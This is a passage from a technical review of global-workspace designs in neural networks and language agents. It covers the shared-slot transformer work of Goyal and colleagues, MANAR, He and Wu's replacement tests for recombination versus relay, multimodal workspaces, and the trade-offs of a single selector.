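A workspace with five slots worked best. Ten slots were hardly better than no workspace, and two were worse. Limited capacity can therefore help a network, which Goyal and colleagues take as support for the bottleneck, but capacity can also be too small. The modules need to specialise and exchange information about different balls to predict how several will move, so forcing them all to read the same content would probably hurt performance on this task.

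Transformers with a workspace learned two other tasks faster than ordinary transformers and reached higher accuracy. One task was to judge whether three clusters of points form an equilateral triangle, and the other, called Sort-of-CLEVR, was to answer questions about coloured shapes. In a third task, the network watched videos in which other objects can cover the target, and had to name the target's final square in a 6-by-6 grid. Accuracy was 71.3% when all modules could write to the workspace through an ordinary softmax, 71.1% when only five could write, and 70.8% for a transformer with direct attention. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so limiting writing to five modules brought no clear benefit.

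In a control on Sort-of-CLEVR, resetting the slots at every layer, so that no contents carried over, made learning much slower, which is evidence that feedback matters. In another control, a transformer with two rounds of ordinary attention per layer, to match the workspace's two steps, did considerably worse than the workspace, so the workspace's advantage doesn't come only from the extra step.

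Goyal and colleagues also trained a language model on WikiText-103, which contains over 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. The model had four modules at each position, which communicated through two workspace slots. It made better predictions with the workspace than when the same modules attended to each other directly, and it did best when only two modules could write to the workspace. But the modular network had performed poorly to begin with, so this doesn't show that a workspace would improve a strong language model.

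A language model also can't have one workspace for a whole text, because that would let early positions read later words. Goyal and colleagues therefore keep a separate version of the workspace for each position. Even with a single slot, only modules at the same position would share the same content. The J-space is divided by position too.

### Adding a workspace to existing transformers

Yuwei Sun and colleagues developed the idea further for images in the *Associative Transformer* (2025). Learned memory vectors select a few image patches through a bottleneck and store information from them. A Hopfield network, a kind of memory that completes a pattern from a similar one, then moves each patch towards the stored contents it resembles most, so different patches can retrieve different contents.

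Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026), in *MANAR*, designed a workspace that can replace the attention layers of a trained transformer. An engineer can copy most of the weights from the old model and train only the parts connected with a new memory of learned concepts. For each input, the layer retrieves $m$ concepts from this memory. Each concept reads all the tokens, as well as its own stored value $c_i$, and combines them into one vector:

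$$r_i = S_{i0}\,c_i + \sum_j S_{ij}\,v_j$$

The weights $S_{i0}, S_{i1}, \dots$ come from a single softmax, so they add up to 1. In the robot, a stored concept such as "danger" might combine with the reports about the toy and the stairs. Because $c_i$ comes from memory, the result can contain something that no mixture of the current reports could.

In a second step, which Jahshan and colleagues call broadcasting, each token reads both the $m$ vectors and its neighbours in the text. Information from distant tokens has to pass through these few vectors, so the layer has a bottleneck. But each concept selects separately, no token is fully excluded, and each token reads with its own query.

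With a single concept, MANAR would make the same global content available to every token, but the weight on that shared vector could vary between tokens because the softmax also includes each token's neighbours. Suppose each token has four neighbours. If the shared vector and all the neighbours score 0, the shared vector gets a weight of 0.20. If the shared vector scores 3 for another token and that token's neighbours score 0, the weight is 0.83. The one-slot result holds only if the workspace is the sole option in the softmax.

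MANAR works well as a replacement for attention. It scored 85.1 on GLUE, a set of language tasks, and classified 83.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly. On long inputs, it ran up to 14.8 times faster than the baselines and used up to 9.3 times less memory. These results show that a transformer can pass its long-distance information through a small store without losing much performance. Fountas and colleagues also proposed a Global Key-Value Workspace for pretrained language models in a 2026 conference poster that Huang and Wang cite.

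The table compares these designs against the five requirements. "Indirect" means that the current contents affect later selections only through what later layers or tokens compute from them.

| Design | One contest | Few places | Exclusion | Common content | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax attention | No | No | No | No | Indirect |
| Shared index | One per token, for several layers | Yes, $K$ | Yes, for that token | No | Indirect |
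| H2O cache | One per head | Yes | Yes, permanently | No | Yes |
| GSM | No, new entries enter automatically | Yes, $M$ | By age only | No | Indirect |
| Goyal and colleagues, several slots, top-$k$ | A few | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Goyal and colleagues, one slot, top-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MANAR | One per concept | Yes, $m$ | No | No | Indirect |

### Testing whether the workspace does the work

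A network with a workspace can learn to work without it, or to use it for something other than sharing information. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) developed a series of tests for this, which they applied mainly to AFGW, a small language model of 6.9 million parameters that they built for the purpose.

AFGW has four modules. One can read only records of who holds which object, another can read only records of where each person is, and the remaining two have no records. For every token the model writes, the modules go through four rounds. In each round, every module submits a packet of information $p_e$, and a single softmax assigns the packets their weights $\pi_e$. All the modules then receive the same mixture:

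$$b = \sum_e \pi_e\, p_e$$

The softmax also has an empty option, so the workspace can carry little or nothing in a round. The current mixture affects both the next contest and what the modules look up in their records. AFGW therefore has a single contest for one place, the same content for all modules, and feedback. The workspace excludes losing packets only approximately, because it holds a mixture. In a set of models trained on less data, however, the packet that mattered received on average between 95.6% and 99.5% of the weight in the round before the receiving module's last lookup in its records.

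To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine both kinds of records. In one of He and Wu's examples, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The first module could send Jeff's name, and the second could then look up where Jeff is. He and Wu call this recombination, and it is how a workspace is supposed to function. If the sending module could read both kinds of records, it could also work out the answer itself and send "room", which the receiving module would only need to repeat. He and Wu call this relay. In both cases the model answers correctly and fails when the workspace is switched off, so neither measuring accuracy nor switching off the workspace can distinguish recombination from relay.

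He and Wu's main test replaces the first module's packet with one from another input, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the model ignores the packet, it still answers "room". If it relays the packet, it answers "kitchen", the correct answer for the other input. If it recombines, it takes Bill's name from the packet, looks up his location in its own records and answers "hospital", which is correct for neither input.

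To check the test, He and Wu built two small networks that could only relay and two that could only recombine. The test identified the method in all 4,096 cases. They then applied it to networks that had learned their own methods.

| Network | Correct, workspace on | Correct, workspace off | Most common answer after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four main AFGW models | 98% | 24% | Recombined, 97% |
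| Sender reads all records, receiver's records unreliable in training | 99.8% | 9% | Relayed, 99.8% |
| Sender reads all records, receiver's records reliable in training | 100% | 24% | Recombined, 100% |
| One module reads all records, output also reads the workspace | 100% | 98% | Unchanged, 100% |

The two models in the middle rows have the same architecture and differ only in their training data. For one, He and Wu scrambled the receiver's records during training, so only the sender could work out the answer. Scrambling them in a quarter of the training examples was enough to make four other models mostly relay.

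In the network in the last row, the module that reads all the records can answer the questions alone, and the broadcast goes nearly unused. Replacing the broadcast with one from another input changed none of 2,048 answers. The network would still do well in an inspection of its design, because it has four modules, a contest and a broadcast to every module. The five requirements concern what modules can receive, so a network can meet them even if its modules don't need what they receive.

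Several controls support the results for the main models. When He and Wu replaced a packet with itself, or replaced one that no module would read, none of the 2,048 answers changed. Two further interventions showed that the message takes effect through the queries the second module uses to search its records. When they left Bill's packet in place but reset these queries to their original values, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original packet and inserted only the queries that Bill's packet had caused, they reproduced the packet's effect in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Random changes to the queries, equal in size to the reset, left over 90% of the effect intact.

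The message works by changing what the receiving module searches for. All the modules receive the same content, and each then selects from its own records.

He and Wu also trained a version with three receiving modules, which held information about people's locations, colours and access rights. Replacing one packet led all three to give the matching recombined answers in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the replacement. One message therefore reaches three readers in the same situation and each uses it differently, unlike in the experiments with separate prompts.

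The contest itself mattered less. When He and Wu fixed the weights at one fifth for each module and the empty option, the trained models still answered 98% of the questions correctly and recombined. The modules could extract what they needed from an even mixture. The experiment shows that common content can be useful without a contest, but four packets may be too few to make exclusion necessary, and a larger system might still need one.

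The tests also work with slots. He and Wu trained two models with a four-slot workspace in the style of Goyal and colleagues. Replacing one packet produced the recombined answer in 235 and 213 of 512 cases. Replacing the sender's packets from three rounds raised this to 432 and 416, about as often as the models answer such questions correctly without intervention, so the message was spread over several rounds of writing to the slots.

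Many networks have other routes besides a workspace, so removing the workspace can give a misleading result. He and Wu added a second connection between the two modules that read records, and trained two models to work with either route. Switching off the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. Yet replacing the packet changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined one, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size, so the models were using the workspace even though they could perform nearly as well without it. For the same reason, although removing the country content seldom changed the answer in Huang and Wang's experiment with flags, the model may still have used it.

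He and Wu also tried the method on a pretrained transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first named the owner of an object and then looked up that person's locker code in a table. Replacing the internal representation of the name raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. In 70 of the 72 cases where the answer changed, restoring the original attention weights at the answer position brought back the old answer, and inserting only the new weights produced the new one. So a pretrained transformer can also use passed-on content to redirect its own search, although He and Wu knew where to find the content and tested only one reader.

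## Separate modules served by one selector

The modules in AFGW were trained together, so they could develop a common format for their messages. An engineer who connects separately trained networks can't rely on this. The household robot might combine a vision network from one laboratory with a language model from another. Both represent the toy on the stairs as a vector, but the entries mean different things in each, so neither network can use the other's vector directly. They need a shared format before one selector can serve both.

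### A shared format for separate networks

Van Rullen and Kanai call their artificial workspace a global latent workspace. It is a vector space into which every network translates its contents, and from which every network translates them back. Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, built one for images and text. They took a finished image network and a finished text network, left both unchanged, and trained only the translators between them and the shared space. The encoders $e_v$ and $e_t$ write images and text into the workspace, and the decoders $d_v$ and $d_t$ turn its contents back into images and text. For an image $x$ with the caption $y$, training favours four properties, each of which also has a version that starts from the caption:

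| Property | Starting from an image | Needs matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $d_t(e_v(x)) = y$ | Yes |
| Alignment | $e_v(x) = e_t(y)$ | Yes |
| Half cycle | $d_v(e_v(x)) = x$ | No |
| Full cycle | $d_v(e_t(d_t(e_v(x)))) = x$ | No |

In the full cycle, the system turns an image into a caption and the caption back into an image, which should match the original. The two cycles let it learn from images without captions and captions without images, so it needed four to seven times fewer matched pairs than a system trained only on matched pairs.

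A shared space also keeps the number of translators small. Ten networks need 20 translators, an encoder and a decoder for each network, whereas translating directly between every pair in both directions would take 90.

A workspace needs more than alignment. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, places both in one space, but it has no decoders to send anything back to the networks that supplied the contents, so Devillers and colleagues don't count it as a global workspace.

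Their own system has the shared format and the broadcast but no competition. They left competition out because they had only two modalities, and only one occupied the workspace at a time. The training procedure determined which one, so the system never had to select between an image and a text. They don't present the system as a full implementation of Baars's theory.

### Chaining operations

A system that works in several steps has to choose what enters the workspace at each step. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, studied this with addition. Young children often add 3 to 4 by counting up from 4, and the system could do the same with three modules. An input module supplies the starting digit, an increment module adds one to the digit in the workspace, and an output module gives the answer. Sums above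 nine wrap around, so 9 plus 4 gives 3.

A router sets three gates at every step. It is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory, and it receives only the number to add. A softmax makes the gates add up to one. If $c_t$ stands for what each module offers at step $t$, the workspace then holds

$$w_t = g^{\text{in}}_t c^{\text{in}}_t + g^{\text{inc}}_t c^{\text{inc}}_t + g^{\text{out}}_t c^{\text{out}}_t$$

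To add 3 to 4, the router should open the input gate once, the increment gate three times and the output gate once, so that the workspace holds 4, 5, 6 and 7 in turn.

The choice has to be close to all-or-none because errors build up along the chain. In the simpler of the two versions, the gate scales both what the increment module reads and what it writes, so a gate of 0.95 keeps about 90% of the content's strength after one increment but only about 40% after nine. Mixing in a few per cent of other content does little harm in a single attention head, but much more over a long chain of operations.

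In that simpler version, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen built the modules by hand and trained only the router. The router solved every combination of a number from 1 to 9 and a starting digit from 0 to 9. In the second version, the starting digit was a handwritten image and the increment module had to learn its operation. Accuracy was 90.0%, and the router, unlike the one in the simpler version, often kept incrementing after giving the answer.

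They then trained the simpler version to add some numbers and tested it on adding others. It did better than an ordinary LSTM and a transformer in every condition except the one where the systems were trained on 1 to 7 and tested on 8. The LSTM and the transformer did worse the further the test number was from the training numbers. Their internal states hardly changed over time, which suggests that they had memorised answers, while the workspace system took longer to add larger numbers.

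This comparison favours the workspace, because its increment module could already add one, while the competing models had to learn addition from scratch. It shows that a router can learn to reuse an operation the right number of times, but it provides little evidence about whether a workspace helps a system discover the operation.

The system also falls short of a global workspace in two ways. First, the gates control what modules take from the workspace as well as what they add. A module with a closed gate gets almost nothing, so the workspace delivers its contents to one module at a time. Second, the router gets no input from the workspace, so the workspace's contents can't influence what enters next. If the increment module produced a wrong result, the router would continue with the same sequence.

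### Training the selector by itself

In both systems, the contents do not affect the choice of what enters. In *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) added a selector that compares the contents. They first trained a workspace with random weights for the different modalities, then froze the workspace and trained only the selector.

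Let $g_i$ be the translated content from module $i$. The selector starts with an equal mixture of all the contents and computes a single query $q$ from it. Each module's content supplies a key $k_i$, and one softmax sets the weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i)}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m)}, \qquad z = \tanh\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big)$$

The decoders then translate $z$ for every module, so a change in the weights affects what every module receives. Van Rullen and Kanai proposed this single-row arrangement.

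Bertin-Johannet and colleagues tested the selector on simple shapes, each described by an image, a text and a list of attributes. They added noise to two of the descriptions and left one clean, so a good selector should find the clean one. The noisier a description was, the less weight the selector tended to give it (a correlation of −0.64). The selector had only 4,544 trainable parameters, compared with 92,578 and 113,340 for two rival systems that also trained their encoders and classifiers. It did better than both at most noise levels that were absent from its training.

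The selector also applied what it learned to new questions and new patterns of noise. After training on one question about the shapes, such as their colour, it helped just as much with the other four. In another test, one type of description was always noisy during training, so the selector could have learned to ignore it. When that type was sometimes the only clean one, accuracy fell by less than five per cent. All the modules share the matrix that computes keys, so the selector can apply what it has learned about one module's content to another's.

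A second experiment used film posters and plot summaries, without added noise, to predict genres. The score was 60.41 with random weights and 65.34 with the selector, which this time was trained together with the workspace. The selector gave more weight to the poster for some films and to the summary for others.

The selector still mixes contents instead of admitting only one, and it computes its query from the current inputs, not from what the workspace held earlier. The shapes task is also unusually easy for a single selector, because all three descriptions concern the same object. If the selector picks the image, the modules lose almost nothing by not receiving the text. Similar redundancy may explain a result in *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025), where agents that had learned by trial and error lost one of their two senses. Agents with a global workspace representation performed nearly as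 well as before, while the others failed completely. The robot's reports about the toy, the question and the battery don't overlap in this way, so selecting one leaves the modules without the information in the other two.

### Agents that share a text

A language agent is a program that stores observations, beliefs and plans as text and calls a language model to work with them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town. These agents put everything into one long record, so nothing has to compete to get in. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose dividing the record among three modules that work in parallel:

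- The perception module rates how salient each observation is.
- The belief module rates the importance of beliefs and draws conclusions from them.
- The desire-and-plan module does the same for goals.

A competition function periodically selects 50 items that may enter a central workspace. Ten places go to the most salient observations. The other 40 go to the beliefs, desires and plans that score highest on a combination of importance, recency and relevance to the current situation. Because of this quota, the eleventh most salient observation is excluded even if it matters more than any of the 40 selected beliefs, desires and plans. An optional refresh function ranks the new items together with those already in the workspace and keeps the best 50, so new items can replace existing ones.

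Depending on the task, the workspace sends new beliefs back to the belief module or new plans back to the desire-and-plan module, but it sends nothing back to perception. This doesn't meet the conditions Butlin and his co-authors set for a global broadcast. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if someone added a module to a conscious person's brain that could send information to the workspace but not receive any, the person would presumably stay conscious, so broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules should be enough. They also reject limited capacity as a requirement, since a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand wouldn't lose consciousness.

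These arguments concern what consciousness requires. They don't show that a workspace with ten thousand items, or one that leaves out some modules, would coordinate a system as well as a small one that reaches every module.

Tait and colleagues rated this proposal as strong on all six of their markers, and no language model as strong on any. But they rated a description, and they point out that engineers designed such systems to match the theory. They also warn that repeated calls to the same language model with different prompts don't amount to separate modules unless each has its own state or role. CogniPair, another system they rated, comes closer to selecting a single winner. Its sub-agents for emotion, memory, planning, social norms and goals each rate the salience of their own content, and the system broadcasts the most salient content in each cycle.

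*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, 2026) also describes a design with one winner per cycle. One agent proposes several thoughts, a second scores each from −5 to +5, and a third picks one. But the candidates all come from the same agent, so the contest isn't between modules. The winner also joins a text that includes earlier winners, and the agents read all of it.

### Whether readers of one text get the same content

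If every module in a language agent is a transformer, each of them reads the shared text with its own queries. Suppose the buffer holds 50 entries, among them the toy, the question and the battery. For simplicity, treat each entry as one position and each module as one attention head. Steering scores the toy at 6 and everything else at 0, speech does the same for the question, and memory for the battery. Each module then gives its preferred entry a weight of

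$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 49} \approx 0.89$$

The three modules received identical text but read mostly different parts of it. Their disagreement is 1.38 bits, close to the maximum of 1.585.

The buffer still serves part of a workspace's function, because every module has access to the entries in it and gives no weight to any others. But it can't guarantee that the modules act on the same entry, so the robot can still drive to the kitchen for water while promising a book from the study.

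With only one entry, this kind of conflict disappears, but the modules may still read different parts of it. A sentence such as "There is a toy on the third stair" has many positions, so the steering module might give most of its weight to "third stair" and the speech module to "toy". In a one-slot workspace, by contrast, every module gets the same vector. A shared sentence gives the modules a common subject and lets each pick out the details it needs, which is probably enough for coordination.

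Designers can also remove the choice by pooling the buffer's contents before any module reads them. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes an agent with four memory slots whose contents are combined into one vector of 16 numbers. The module that selects actions and the module that models the agent itself both receive this vector, so they get the same mixture of all four slots.

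To find out which modules use an entry in a language agent's buffer, researchers could apply He and Wu's replacement test. The buffer is ordinary text, so they would only have to edit a sentence and see which modules behave differently.

### The case for selecting and broadcasting in a cycle

Most arguments for a workspace treat selection and broadcast separately. Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* that repeating the two in a cycle has three further benefits for robots.

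First, the system can use its modules in any order. Five modules and six steps allow $5^6 = 15{,}625$ sequences. A fixed pipeline would need a branch for each, while a cycle needs only the five modules and a selector to switch between them.

Second, the system can learn shortcuts. A memory module receives every broadcast, so it can record that content A led to B and then to C. When A next appears, the memory module can offer C straight away, so the system reaches C in two cycles instead of three.

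Third, urgent information can interrupt. If a robot's fingers sense that an object is slipping, that signal can win the next selection and reach the vision and movement modules at the same time.

Nakanishi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested none of these claims, and add that everything depends on how good the selection is. The addition experiment supports part of the first claim, because the router learned to call the same modules in different sequences. But the router didn't have to change a sequence partway through, as a robot would need to do.

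The third claim depends on details that are easy to get wrong in a design. In Shang's system, a cycle ends only when all its phases have finished. If retrieving memories, proposing thoughts, scoring them and choosing one take two seconds each, every thought takes eight seconds. The published algorithm also accepts new outside input only after the system has responded, so even an urgent report of a slipping object would have to wait.

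### What one selection costs

Suppose steering needs the report about the toy, speech needs the question and memory needs the battery level, all at the same time. With separate selection, each module gets its report in the first cycle. A single selector with one place takes three cycles to deliver all three reports, so the average wait is two cycles. For $n$ modules that each need a different report, the average wait is $(n+1)/2$ cycles.

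Waiting leads to loss when information goes out of date. If the person who asked the question leaves after two cycles and the question is third in line, the answer comes too late. Loss is also unavoidable if needs arise faster than the selector can serve them. If each of the three modules needs something new in 40% of cycles, an average of 1.2 needs arise per cycle and the selector serves only one, so about 20 are waiting after 100 cycles.

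Designs differ in what happens to content that isn't selected. In Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal, a belief that fails to enter the workspace stays in its module and can compete again. In Shang's, the system replaces the shared text with a summary when the text gets too long. It first saves lessons and decisions from the text to long-term memory, but any detail left out of both the summary and that memory is lost.

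A single selector gives the modules a common message they can use to coordinate. This outweighs its drawbacks when modules often need the same information, or when conflicting actions are worse than slow ones. For example, a robot on a staircase has to coordinate its whole body to stop, but it can answer a question and check its battery at the same time without coordinating the two.

Combining information from different modules doesn't require a common message. He and Wu also trained models whose modules sent messages directly to one another. Their tests again showed that a message changed what the receiving module looked up in its own records. With only two modules that hold records, a direct message does everything a broadcast would. A broadcast is more useful when several modules need the same message, as in their version with three receivers.

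An engineer can also reduce the delay by adding selectors. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest running several workspaces in parallel to get past the limits of one. Two selectors would serve the robot's three needs in two cycles instead of three, but they could send different messages to different modules at the same time. Each added selector shortens the wait but makes such conflicts more likely. If every reader has its own selector, no reader has to wait, and the system is arranged like softmax attention.
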